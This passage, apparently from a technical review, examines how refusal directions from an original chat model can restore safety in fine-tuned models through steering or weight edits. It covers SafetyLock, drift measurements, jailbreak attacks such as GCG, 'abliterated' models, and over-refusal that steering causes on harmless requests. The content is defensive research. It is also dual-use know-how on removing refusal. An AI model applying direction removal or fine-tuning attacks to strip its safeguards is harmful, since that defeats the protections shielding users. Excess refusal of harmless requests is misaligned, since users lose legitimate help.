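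The equivalence blurs a common distinction between steering and weight edits. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, treats steering as a wrapper around a model. It excludes steering from its comparisons of weight edits because steering leaves no repaired checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Constant steering such as SafetyLock's can produce a repaired checkpoint, so researchers could compare it with weight edits on equal terms.

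SafetyLock therefore also pushes harmless requests towards refusal just as strongly as harmful ones. If the repaired model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, the difference must come from what the fine-tuned model already computes about them. As explained earlier, steering can work this way when fine-tuning has only weakened the refusal signal. Zhu and colleagues report that the steered model still answers nearly all ordinary requests, but Han and Takahashi retested SafetyLock on eight public fine-tuned models and found a sharp rise in over-refusal.

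### Results after three kinds of fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues tested SafetyLock on three chat models, Meta's Llama-3 8B and 70B and Mistral-Large-2, a model with 123 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. They damaged each model in three ways, always with five passes through the data:

- **Harmful examples.** These are the answers that human raters rejected in HH-RLHF, a public set of paired answers for training helpful and harmless assistants. The main results apparently use ten of them, and further tests use up to 10,000.
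- **Identity-shifting examples.** These are the ten from the 2023 experiments.
- **Alpaca.** This is the first 50,000 examples of the harmless instruction dataset.

The Alpaca setting is harsher than the 2023 experiments because it uses five passes instead of one. More than half of the unrepaired Llama-3 8B model's answers to harmful requests received the worst grade.

The table shows each measure without SafetyLock and with it. The harmfulness score and rate come from HEx-PHI, and the ASR comes from AdvBench.

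| Model and fine-tuning data | Score | Rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, harmful | 4.13 → 1.36 | 70.01% → 3.33% | 49.24% → 0.19% |
| Llama-3 8B, identity-shifting | 3.19 → 1.07 | 53.33% → 1.21% | 38.46% → 5.19% |
| Llama-3 8B, Alpaca | 3.23 → 1.04 | 54.24% → 0.03% | 42.88% → 0.19% |
| Llama-3 70B, harmful | 3.11 → 1.16 | 45.76% → 3.64% | 44.81% → 3.33% |
| Llama-3 70B, identity-shifting | 2.12 → 1.30 | 15.63% → 5.58% | 9.42% → 1.67% |
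| Llama-3 70B, Alpaca | 2.26 → 1.22 | 30.61% → 5.15% | 20.77% → 1.15% |
| Mistral-Large-2, harmful | 4.71 → 2.28 | 85.45% → 1.52% | 80.77% → 16.92% |
| Mistral-Large-2, identity-shifting | 4.79 → 1.38 | 92.12% → 0% | 82.50% → 10.00% |
| Mistral-Large-2, Alpaca | 2.84 → 1.35 | 49.09% → 5.15% | 19.23% → 1.82% |

SafetyLock lowered every measure in every setting, usually by a lot. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, it reduced the number of worst-grade answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI from 101 to 17 for Llama-3 70B, from 162 to 17 for Mistral-Large-2, and from 179 to at most one for Llama-3 8B. Zhu and colleagues also found reductions in all 11 categories of harmful request. This is strong evidence that vectors from the original model can change how a fine-tuned model responds to harmful requests.

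The weakest result is for Mistral-Large-2 after harmful fine-tuning. Its harmfulness rate is only 1.52%, but its average grade is still 2.28. If only 1.52% of answers were graded 5, at least 40% must have been graded above 1 to produce that average, so many replies were somewhat harmful without getting the worst grade. The ASR of 16.92% also suggests an incomplete repair, although it was measured on different requests and by string matching, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

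The table has no row for the original models, so it doesn't show whether models with SafetyLock are less safe than the originals, as safe or safer. A steered model could refuse harmful requests more often than the original did, and on these measures that would look like a better repair.

Some of the figures can't be right as printed. One request out of 330 is 0.30%, so a harmfulness rate of 0.03% is impossible. The true value is probably 0% or 0.30%. The rates of 15.63% and 5.58% for Llama-3 70B don't correspond to a whole number of requests either. AdvBench has 520 instructions in its standard version, so one successful attack is 0.19%. Most of the ASRs fit that total, but the ASRs of 3.33%, 1.67% and 1.82% with SafetyLock don't. The 3.33% and 1.82% figures match 11 and 6 requests out of 330, so they may belong to the other benchmark.

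The figures for Mistral-Large-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, without SafetyLock, are also inconsistent. If 49.09% of its answers were graded 5, the average score would be 2.96 even if every other answer was graded 1, but the reported average is 2.84. The abstract's main claim, a fall from 60% to below 1% in models fine-tuned on toxic data, doesn't match any row of the table. These discrepancies don't undermine the finding that SafetyLock greatly reduces harmful answers, since most of the reductions are far larger than the errors. But the table is a poor basis for ranking models or settings that differ by a few points.

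Zhu and colleagues also increased the number of harmful training examples. With 10,000 examples, the ASR was 62.31% without SafetyLock and 3.46% with it. They take this large reduction as a sign of resilience. But 3.46% is 18 successful attacks out of 520, compared with one in the main results for Llama-3 8B. The increase is consistent with heavier fine-tuning gradually making the original model's directions less effective, though two figures aren't enough to establish a trend.

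## Whether the original model's direction still works after fine-tuning

SafetyLock's results show that vectors from the original model can still reduce harmful answers after fine-tuning. They say less about how much of the original refusal mechanism survives. When researchers write that a direction "transfers", or that fine-tuning "preserves" it, they may mean any of these claims:

- The difference in means computed in the fine-tuned model points the same way as the one from the original model. The usual measure is cosine similarity.
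- Harmful and harmless requests still lie apart along the old direction in the fine-tuned model.
- Adding the old direction still makes the fine-tuned model refuse.
- Adding it restores the lost safety, so that the model again refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### A direction that turns but still works

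Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first rises with the harmfulness of the request, the second is a refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the second number exceeds 2. In the original model, harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (3, 4), so the refusal direction is (3, 4). Fine-tuning then wipes out the refusal signal and changes nothing else. Harmful requests now average (3, 0), and the new difference in means is also (3, 0). The cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one is

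(3 × 3 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 3) = 0.6

which is an angle of 53 degrees. By this measure the direction has changed a lot. Yet adding the old vector takes a harmful request from (3, 0) to (6, 4), and the model refuses. Adding the new vector takes it to (6, 0), and the model answers. The outdated vector works better because the new one has lost the component that triggers refusal.

The old direction also still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, though less well. Harmful requests now lie at 1.8 along it instead of 5, and harmless ones remain at 0. But the old vector doesn't restore the lost safety. Adding it moves harmless requests to (3, 4), so the model refuses those too. Changing the strength doesn't help, as in the earlier case of a lost refusal signal.

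The repair would work in a milder case, where fine-tuning had only reduced the refusal signal for harmful requests from 4 to 1.5. The cosine would then be 0.89, and adding a quarter of the old vector would raise the second number to 2.5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones.

A direction can also stop working even if it hasn't changed. Fine-tuning might leave all these averages the same but change the later layers, so that the model refuses only when the second number exceeds 10. The cosine would be 1 and the separation would be unchanged, but adding the old vector to a harmful request would raise the second number only to 8, and the model would still answer.

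### SafetyLock's evidence from one head

Zhu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning preserves the direction, partly by comparing one attention head's activations in the original model and in fine-tuned versions. The plots look much alike, and the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, is below 10⁻⁵. For two bell curves of equal width, that would mean fine-tuning had moved the centre by less than 0.005 standard deviations.

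If fine-tuning barely changes a head's activations for either safe or unsafe answers, the head's safety direction barely changes and still separates the two. But Llama-3 8B has about a thousand heads, and Zhu and colleagues picked this one for its accuracy in the original model. The fine-tuned models answer far more harmful requests than the original does, so something must have changed, apparently outside this head.

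The way SafetyLock collects activations is another reason for caution about the similarity of the plots. A head near the output may only detect that a supplied answer sounds like a refusal, and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions is unlikely to destroy that ability. The fall in harmful answers after steering is therefore much better evidence than the plots that the vectors still work.

### Drift during fine-tuning

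Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained for ten epochs on harmless data: 6,659 worked solutions to reasoning problems and 10,000 examples from Alpaca. They used LoRA, which leaves the existing weights fixed and trains small extra matrices, here only in the attention steps. At several points they recomputed the difference in means at the last token of the prompt and compared it with the original at each layer.

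The direction drifted in all three models. The sharpest change came early and was clear after one epoch, so even a short fine-tuning run may shift the direction. In the two Llama models, drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was greater in the middle layers, although the deep layers also drifted strongly.

This result need not conflict with SafetyLock's tiny KL divergence, because the two measure different things. SafetyLock's figure is for one head processing a finished answer, while Du and colleagues measured the whole residual stream at the end of the request, just before the reply. Steering has to take effect at that point, so their measurement is probably more relevant to restoring refusal.

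If fine-tuning has rotated the direction that controls refusal, steering along the original direction is less effective. Let c be the cosine between the old and new directions. A push of length 1 along the old direction moves the activation by c along the new one and by √(1 − c²) at right angles to it. These distances are 0.9 and 0.44 when c = 0.9, and 0.5 and 0.87 when c = 0.5. In the second case, doubling the strength would restore the full movement along the new direction, but it would also double the sideways movement, which may garble the text.

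In the first example above, the refusal mechanism may not have rotated at all. A difference in means mixes harmfulness with refusal. When a model stops refusing, the refusal component shrinks and the measured direction turns towards harmfulness, even if neither underlying direction has changed. If so, the drift partly results from the loss of refusal, and we can infer little from its size about whether the old vector will work.

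Du and colleagues suspect that drift is one cause of lost safety, and they tested this by trying to prevent it. Let h be the activation for a token in the training data, and r the original refusal direction at that layer, scaled to length 1. The projection r·h is how far the activation lies along the direction. They added a penalty for changes in this projection at every layer:

loss = ordinary training loss + α × (sum of |r·h now − r·h at the start|)

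Here α is the weight of the penalty, not the steering strength. In one version they applied a mild penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training, and in another they applied a strong penalty (α of 1 or 2) for the first epochs and then trained normally. The table gives the average ASR over six sets of harmful prompts, four of which use jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

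| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty | Strong early penalty | Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.12% | 61.18% | 28.82% | 20.49% | 12.88% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.73% | 71.30% | 62.70% | 37.88% | 9.15% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.91% | 69.09% | 36.27% | 33.52% | 17.58% |

The penalty reduced both drift and harmful answers, with almost no loss of reasoning accuracy in these versions. Llama-2 scored 66.00% on the reasoning test after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.20% with the mild penalty. The penalty reduced harmful answers much less on Llama-3, by only 8.6 points with the mild version. The safety examples also account for much of the ASR reduction in the last column. On Llama-2, they reduced the ASR to 35.27% without any penalty.

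I think these results show that movement along the original direction matters for safety during fine-tuning. They are less clear about the direction's rotation, because the penalty holds constant how far activations lie along the old direction, which preserves the strength of the refusal signal as well as its direction. A penalty along a random direction would have been a useful control, since any penalty on changes to the activations might limit the damage somewhat. Penalising only the last layer helped less than penalising all of them, with an ASR of 48.33% on Llama-2 compared with 28.82%. Du and colleagues infer from this that the refusal direction forms gradually across the layers.

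Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, offer indirect evidence that a steering vector can keep working while the model's weights change. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on data in which a small share of the examples taught an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or excessive formality. In one condition, they steered the model towards the trait during training. Because the vector already produced the trait, training put less pressure on the weights to learn it. These models showed the trait substantially less often than models trained on the same data without steering. If the vector had quickly stopped producing the trait, that pressure should have returned. The traits were ones of style and manner, though, and refusal may behave differently.

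### Larger changes in training

The direction can change more when the two models differ in their safety training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), by a different group led by Hongzhe Du, compared pre-trained models with the chat models made from them. Han and Takahashi summarise its finding as limited transfer of refusal directions from the pre-trained models to the chat models. This result is a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning. SafetyLock takes its vectors from a model that already refuses, whereas a pre-trained model hasn't yet had the training that teaches a chat model to refuse. A pre-trained model may represent harm, but its difference in means may contain little that controls refusal.

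Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also started from the pre-trained models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They used three methods to train each model to refuse: imitating example answers, imitating answers that follow written-out reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The two imitation methods used the same 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs paired answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the pre-trained model's and from those produced by the other two methods.

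Plain imitation and ORPO gave directions more similar to each other than to the one from the reasoning method, but even their cosine similarity in Gemma fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. Models with the same pre-trained weights and safety prompts from the same dataset can therefore have noticeably different refusal directions, although the different training sets may explain part of the gap. Some developers of public models do their own instruction training from the pre-trained weights. Because their models did not start from the official chat model, there is less reason to expect its vector to work in them.

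Nguyen and colleagues' steering tests also show that a vector can fail for reasons unrelated to drift. They steered their newly trained models along refusal directions without further fine-tuning. For the Llama model trained by plain imitation, accuracy on a set of MMLU questions was 35.5% without steering, 16.5% at α = 5 and 0% at α = 10. The Gemma model trained the same way stayed between 53% and 55% when steered. So if a vector from the original model garbles a fine-tuned Llama's output, drift may not be the cause, and one should check whether the same steering also garbles the original model's output.

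### Old and new directions in the same model

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of refusal directions before and after fine-tuning in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They used Arditi and colleagues' procedure to compute the directions in original models and in public versions fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance.

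Fine-tuning often changed where the procedure found its best direction. In Llama-2 7B, the chosen layer moved from 14 to 13 in the medical version and to 12 in the law and finance versions. In Gemma-2 9B, it moved from 31 to 21 in the medical version and stayed at 31 in the finance version. In four of the five models, the procedure also chose an earlier token. The procedure selects only the best of many candidates, so a shift of one or two layers may only mean that several candidates scored about the same. The ten-layer shift in the medical Gemma is harder to explain that way.

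They then took the medical Llama-2 and tested the old direction and the new one at both layers. They edited the weights instead of adding a fixed vector. If W is the matrix that writes the output of the attention step or the MLP into the residual stream, the edit is

W' = W + α r rᵀ W

For an output h, this gives h' = h + α(r·h)r. The edit therefore strengthens the existing component of h along r, so it has no effect on a request for which that component is zero.

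The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in three settings. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when appended to a harmful request. In the second setting, the attacker leaves out the chat template and manipulates how the program picks the next token.

| Direction and layer | GCG | Altered decoding | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31% | 18.4% | 0% |
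| Original direction, layer 13 | 4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Original direction, layer 14 | 20% | 11.6% | 1% |
| New direction, layer 13 | 25% | 16.4% | 0% |
| New direction, layer 14 | 27% | 18.6% | 1% |
| New minus original, layer 13 | 4% | 13.6% | 3% |
| New minus original, layer 14 | 18% | 14.4% | 1% |

The original direction did better than the new one under both attacks and at both layers. The choice of layer mattered a lot under GCG but little under altered decoding (10.8% and 11.6%), so I would put more weight on the comparison between directions than on the one between layers. Steering with the difference between the two directions also matched the original direction's 4% ASR under GCG, but raised the ASR on plain requests to 3%.

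The earlier example suggests one way this could happen. After fine-tuning, harmful requests lay at (3, 0), which still has a component of 1.8 along the old direction. If an edit adds 1.5 times this component along the old direction, a harmful request moves by (1.62, 2.16) to (4.62, 2.16), and the model refuses. The edit works because the old direction includes both harmfulness and refusal, so the harmfulness that the model still represents can be used to restore the missing refusal signal. Harmless requests have no component along the old direction, so the edit doesn't move them. The same edit along the new direction moves the harmful request to (7.5, 0), and the model answers.

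Chhabra and colleagues used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts to investigate why the old direction works better. They first measured how well each direction separates the two groups at layer 13, dividing the distance between the group means by the pooled standard deviation. Separation was worse in the fine-tuned model than in the original along the old direction, the new one, and a third direction computed from half the prompts and tested on the other half. Because separation fell along all three, a general loss of separation can't explain the old direction's advantage.

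Their next measure, "write", is how much the attention step and MLP at layer 13 contribute along a direction when the request is harmful. Fine-tuning reduced this by roughly a quarter for both directions. Almost all of the loss came from changes in the layer's inputs rather than its own weights, so the damage must have happened earlier in the model. This fits the mildest kind of damage described earlier, in which the refusal signal has weakened but not vanished. It also suggests that an edit or a push at layer 13 can make up for the weaker signal from earlier layers.

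The two directions did differ in how selective they were. At the last token before the reply, the layer's output along the original direction was much larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while the contrast along the new direction was weak. Strengthening the layer's output along the original direction therefore mainly affects harmful requests, at the token from which the model predicts the first word of its reply.

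The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the direction's age. The original direction came from the last token and the new one from the fifth-to-last, so the new direction may have done worse for that reason. A new direction from the last token would have been a fairer comparison. The selectivity measurements also used an extra projection, part of the full repair method, that the edits in the table left out.

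Chhabra and colleagues may not have applied the two directions with equal strength either. Since r appears twice in the formula, the size of the edit grows with the square of r's length. They used α = 0.015 for attention and 0.01 for the MLP. If they scaled r to length 1, the edit increased the layer's output along r by at most 1.5%, and such a small change in one layer would be unlikely to cut GCG's success from 31% to 4%. If they kept the original lengths, the old and new directions probably differed in length, so the same α produced edits of different sizes. Comparing each direction's best result across a range of strengths would settle this.

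The medical Llama-2 also had no lost safety to recover on plain requests, where its ASR was already 0%. The experiment tested resistance to attacks in one model, using an edit that amplifies existing output. It is good evidence that an original direction can still control refusal after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence for adding a constant vector, as SafetyLock does. The study's best recovery on plain requests was in the finance version of Gemma-2 9B, where the full repair method reduced the ASR from 21% to 0%.

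### Cosine and recovery in public models

If cosine similarity predicted whether a repair would work, an operator could compute it for each fine-tuned model and skip those with low values. Han and Takahashi tested this idea on 20 public models. They computed a refusal direction in each at a fixed layer near the middle and compared it with the direction in the corresponding official chat model. The cosines ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the versions of Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.71 to 0.98 among the versions of Qwen3-1.7B.

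The amount of drift evidently varies within a family of models. However, the Llama range may exaggerate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, because the group includes the pre-trained model and an "Abliterated" version, named for the deliberate removal of refusal.

The cosines were only weakly related to how much a model had deteriorated. Two Qwen models, Sushi-Coder and DynaGuard, had directions close to the original, yet their average scores over four measures (safety, cyber-misuse, over-refusal and general ability) were 13.8 and 10.1 points below the official model's.

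The cosines also did not predict recovery. Han and Takahashi's own repair is a weight edit of the same form as the one above, using directions from the official chat model. It raised the average score of Aegis-SFT-DPO, a Llama model with a low cosine, by 6.5 points, but Sushi-Coder gained only 0.1. Three other Llama models got worse by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

These are useful counterexamples in both directions, but they come from a harsh test of cosine similarity. The average score includes over-refusal and general ability, so a repair that restored refusal perfectly could still lower it. The edit also used a separate direction for every layer, while the cosine came from a single layer. A cosine measured at the layers of the intervention might better predict refusals of harmful requests alone. For now, there is little reason to rule out a repair because its cosine is low or to approve one because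 its cosine is high.

Han and Takahashi's retest of SafetyLock gives more direct evidence on whether steering with an old vector recovers lost safety. They took directions that Zhu and colleagues had released for the official Llama-3.2-1B chat model and added them to the eight other models in the Llama group, always with α = 6. Their safety score is the percentage of harmful prompts with which the model did not comply, averaged over five benchmarks. The official model scored 55.8, while the other eight averaged 50.9 without steering and 56.6 with SafetyLock.

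On average, SafetyLock recovered all of the lost refusals of harmful prompts, but it did not restore the original behaviour because over-refusal also rose. The old vector may still have controlled refusal while the models no longer produced enough contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Alternatively, α = 6 could have been too strong for such small models. The retest used no other strength that would help to tell these explanations apart.

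The difference of about six points also depends on the judges. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict of three judge models. When they scored their own repair with one judge at a time, the change in safety for the small models could be a gain or a loss depending on the judge. I trust the conclusion that the old vectors still have an effect more than the exact share of safety the vectors recovered.

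### Translating the vector

If fine-tuning really has rotated the activation space, one can try to translate the old vector instead of adding it unchanged. One runs both models on the same texts, records their activations at the same layer, and fits a matrix M that brings the original model's activations as close as possible to the fine-tuned model's:

minimise the sum over all texts t of |M h_original(t) − h_fine-tuned(t)|²

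One then adds α·Mv instead of α·v. Han and Takahashi cite work in which learned maps between activation spaces transferred steering across model families. Such a map is nearly essential there because activation vectors in unrelated models may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position may not represent the same thing. Fine-tuned versions of one model start from a shared space, so it makes sense to try the unchanged vector first.

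Suppose that fine-tuning rotates every activation by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and that the later layers adjust to this. The old refusal direction (3, 4) now corresponds to (−4, 3). The cosine between these is 0, so adding (3, 4) pushes the activation at right angles to refusal. A map between the two models' activations, fitted on enough varied text, would learn the quarter turn and convert (3, 4) to (−4, 3).

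The choice of texts used to fit M matters a great deal, because M can capture the loss of refusal along with the change of coordinates. Since v is a difference between two averages, Mv is the translated harmful average minus the translated harmless average. If M fits well on the same requests that produced v, Mv is just the fine-tuned model's own difference in means, including any loss of refusal. In the first example, such a map would turn (3, 4) into (3, 0), and steering with the result would do nothing.

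Fitting the map on ordinary text avoids this, because fine-tuning did not remove any refusals there. But if activations on ordinary text hardly vary along the refusal direction, they contain little information about how fine-tuning changed that direction, and the fitted map may translate it inaccurately.

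## Choosing the layer and the strength

To restore refusal, an operator adds a vector from the original model to the fine-tuned model's activations, and must choose the layer and the strength. Most rules for choosing the layer require a model that still refuses, so the operator can apply them once, to the original model. The right strength also depends on how much of the refusal signal fine-tuning has removed, which varies between fine-tuned models.

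### Scoring candidates by their effect on refusal

Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate vector for every layer and closing token. In Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and five closing tokens, this gives 160 candidates. They score each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that they did not use to compute the vectors:

- The bypass score is the average log-odds of a refusal token on harmful prompts after they remove the direction. Lower is better.
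- The induce score is the same average on harmless prompts after they add the vector. Higher is better.
- The KL score measures side effects. It is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without the direction.

They choose the candidate direction with the lowest bypass score, provided that its induce score is above 0, its KL score is below 0.1 and its layer is not in the last fifth of the model. They exclude the last layers because removing a direction close to the output might only stop the model from writing "I", and they wanted a direction that represents something more general than a single word. SafetyLock's most accurate head is in the 31st of 32 layers, so it would fail the layer condition.

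The chosen layers range from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, so using the middle layer by default is risky.

For a repair, this rule gives too much weight to removing refusal, which explains the weak vector for Llama-3 70B. Cheng and colleagues use a more balanced version that converts the bypass and induce scores to probabilities and minimises the bypass probability minus the induce probability. With scores of −7.84 and 0.13, the Llama-3 70B vector gets 0.0004 − 0.53 = −0.53. Another vector with a bypass score of −2 and an induce score of 3 would get 0.12 − 0.95 = −0.83 and would be chosen instead, although it is worse at removing refusal.

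A good induce score shows only that a vector is strong enough to cause refusal. The score rises when the vector makes the model refuse harmless prompts, which a repair should avoid, so the best strength for the repair may be well below the one used in the search.

The full search works on the original model but not on one that fine-tuning has badly damaged. Arditi and colleagues discard harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse, which could leave few prompts to test. The bypass score would also be low for every candidate, because the model already complies. An operator can still use the induce score to check whether the original model's vector causes refusal in the fine-tuned model.

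### Comparing activations instead of replies

To choose among the same kind of candidates, COSMIC, the method of Siu and colleagues, first finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts produce the least similar activations. It then adds each candidate vector on harmless prompts and removes it on harmful ones, and measures the average activations in those layers. The score is

cos(harmless with vector added, harmful) + cos(harmful with direction removed, harmless)

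Adding a good vector should make the model's activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful ones, and removing it should do the reverse. COSMIC generally performed about as well as the output-based search on ordinary chat models.

Siu and colleagues also tested COSMIC on models that a system prompt had made refuse everything. When they used the system prompt only with the prompts for choosing a vector, the results usually changed little. When they also used it with the prompts for computing the vectors, the best vector for Qwen2.5-72B induced refusals on 1% of harmless prompts instead of 63%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate only fell from 100% to 95%. So COSMIC can still choose a good vector without a contrast between refusing and complying, but a vector computed without that contrast may be useless.

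Fine-tuned models can have the opposite problem, because they answer everything. Siu and colleagues tested five weakly aligned models, two of them public versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for uncensored compliance. At α = 1, vectors from these models reduced the attack success rate by 10–20% with little extra refusal of harmless prompts, which Siu and colleagues present as a success. The low over-refusal may be a sign of weak vectors, since the same kind of steering at the same α made the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B refuse 98% of harmless prompts.

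COSMIC's score can't detect this weakness. In the earlier example where fine-tuning removed the refusal signal, adding the fine-tuned model's own vector, (3, 0), makes harmless requests match harmful ones perfectly, yet the model refuses neither. COSMIC can run on either model, but running it on the original is safer. One could also test layers in the fine-tuned model while keeping the original model's harmful activations as the target, though Siu and colleagues did not try this.

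### Projecting vectors onto words

In *SCANS* (2025), Cao, Yang and Zhao look for layers whose vectors promote refusal words. They wanted to reduce over-refusal, but their rule for choosing layers would also work for restoring refusal. They compute the difference in means at every layer, divide the layers into early, middle and late thirds, and extract the main component of the vectors in each third. Multiplying each component by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

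In Llama-2 7B, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the middle layers included "rejected", "impossible", "reject" and "cannot". Those for the early and late layers had no obvious connection with refusal.

To check their choice, the researchers steered each third of the model's layers in turn. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose on WikiText-2 from 7.76 without steering to 2,946 with steering in the early layers, 9.32 in the middle layers and 8.15 in the late layers. The middle layers gave better control than the late ones, despite slightly higher perplexity. On OKTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, the model refused 0.33% of questions with middle-layer steering and 7.00% with late-layer steering.

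This rule needs only the original model, and an operator can repeat it on the fine-tuned one with little compute. But unreadable top tokens are only weak evidence that a vector won't work. Cheng and colleagues found that the difference-in-means vector for Llama 3.2 3B steered refusal very well, although its top tokens had no clear link to refusal or harm. They saw tokens related to refusal or harm only after passing the vector through individual attention heads.

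### Choosing heads by probe accuracy

SafetyLock ranks attention heads by probe accuracy, which requires only the original model. The same ranking could be done on a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses, because the answers come from a dataset rather than from the model. But a head with an accurate probe may have no influence on the reply. Re-ranking the heads after fine-tuning would show whether the information the probes detect had moved, but not whether steering those heads still causes refusals.

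### If the responsible layer has moved

A rule applied only to the original model can't detect whether the layer it would choose changes after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues found such changes. Their repair used the original model's direction at the layer chosen in the fine-tuned model. They could run the full search on the fine-tuned model, a medical Llama-2, because it still refused plain harmful requests.

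Other results suggest that the best layer is often the same across versions of a model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied Arditi and colleagues' search to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the pre-trained model, one trained on example answers and the official chat model. The search selected layer 11 each time, but a different token (the fourth-to-last, second-to-last and last, respectively). For both Gemma-2 9B and a small Qwen model, it selected the same layer and token in the pre-trained and chat versions.

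*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examined four models after fine-tuning attacks with few samples. As the attack dose rose from 50 to 100, most of the weight change extended into deeper layers, but the measured depth at which refusal recovers stayed the same. So the layers that fine-tuning changes most are not necessarily the best place for a repair. Removing the refusal direction is also a poor way to find the best place, since removing it at the final layer alone eliminated refusal.

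A practical approach is to test steering in the fine-tuned model at several layers that worked well in the original. Cao and colleagues report that the choice among the middle layers makes little difference, so a shift of one or two layers may not matter when steering covers a band of layers. A ten-layer shift, like the one in Chhabra and colleagues' medical Gemma, could move refusal outside that band.

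### How the push reaches the output

Cheng and colleagues' study helps explain why the layer matters. Steering mostly changes the information that attention heads pass on (their values), not which tokens they attend to. Freezing the values at their unsteered activations reduced the effect of steering by 64% on average across three chat models.

The vector also acts directly on the MLPs, and the balance between the two routes varies by model. The table shows the share of harmless requests each model answered while Cheng and colleagues steered it towards refusal. A high figure in the last two columns means steering depended on the blocked route.

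| Model | Full steering | Direct effect on values blocked | Direct effect on MLPs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 89% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2% | 19% | 62% |

Fine-tuning that changes how later heads compute their values might therefore weaken steering more in the Llama model than in the Qwen model. This is only a guess, because none of the three models had been fine-tuned further. Cheng and colleagues steered each model at only one layer, so their results don't show why one layer works better than another.

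Their derivation does suggest why strength has an upper limit. Before each attention step and MLP, these models rescale the token's vector to a standard size. If h is the activation and s the push, adding s therefore shrinks the part that came from h by a factor of

|h| / |h + s|

where the bars denote length. Suppose that the push is at right angles to h. With a push one fifth as long as h, the factor is 0.98, so the later layers still receive nearly all of the original information at full size. With a push as long as h, it is 0.71, and with one three times as long, 0.32. A very strong push therefore drowns out the request and the text so far.

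### Units of strength

The same α can mean very different pushes. Suppose that at some layer

- the difference in means has length 10,
- activations typically have length 50,
- their standard deviation along the refusal direction is 2.5.

The table expresses a push of length 10 in the units that researchers use.

| Unit | Strength for a push of length 10 |
|---|---|
| Raw difference in means | 1 |
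| Vector scaled to length 1 | 10 |
| Standard deviations along the direction | 4 |
| Fraction of typical activation length | 0.2 |
| Weight edit, direction scaled to length 1 | 2.5 |
| Weight edit, raw difference in means | 0.025 |

Arditi and colleagues use the first unit, always with a strength of 1. Inference-Time Intervention uses standard deviations, calculated separately for each head. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) rescales each vector to the typical size of activations at its layer, which makes its strengths easier to compare between layers.

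The last two rows assume that the layer's output for a harmful request has a component of 4 along the direction. With r scaled to length 1, the weight edit h' = h + α(r·h)r adds α times this component, so a push of 10 requires α = 10/4 = 2.5. If r keeps its length of 10, α falls by a factor of 100, because r appears twice in the formula. These conversions hold only when the component is 4; for a harmless request with a component of 1, the same edits give a push of 2.5.

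In the tests on weakly aligned models, α had yet another meaning. It set where the activation ended up along r, rather than how far it moved. Siu and colleagues first removed the activation's component along r, then added the harmless average and α times the difference in means. In the first toy example, harmless requests averaged 1.4 along an arrow of length 5, so α = 1 would put every request at 6.4, wherever it started.

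SafetyLock's α doesn't fit into the table, because its push depends on the spread and size of each number in each head's output.

The number of layers steered also matters. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer, while SCANS steers the middle layers, numbered 10 to 20 in Llama-2 7B. With α = 3, steering at all eleven layers would add a total of 33 times the difference in means if the vectors were identical and nothing between the layers reduced their effect.

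A steering vector's length is only a rough guide to how strongly it affects refusal. Cheng and colleagues set 85–96% of the entries in their steering vectors to zero and kept most of the effect, so much of a vector may contribute little to refusal.

### SafetyLock's sweeps

Zhu and colleagues varied α and the number of heads K in Llama-3 8B and 70B. With K = 24, harmfulness fell sharply as α rose from 0 to 4, then gradually increased at higher values. The larger model was less sensitive. They recommend an α of about 4 to 6, although the lower end looks safer because of that increase.

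In Llama-3 8B, steering just six heads gave most of the benefit, lowering the average harmfulness score from about 4.0 to 1.7 and the share of worst-grade answers from 70% to around 15%. Results improved more slowly up to 24 heads, where they were generally best, and some measures worsened slightly at 96. The main experiments use 24 heads for the 8B model and 48 for the 70B model.

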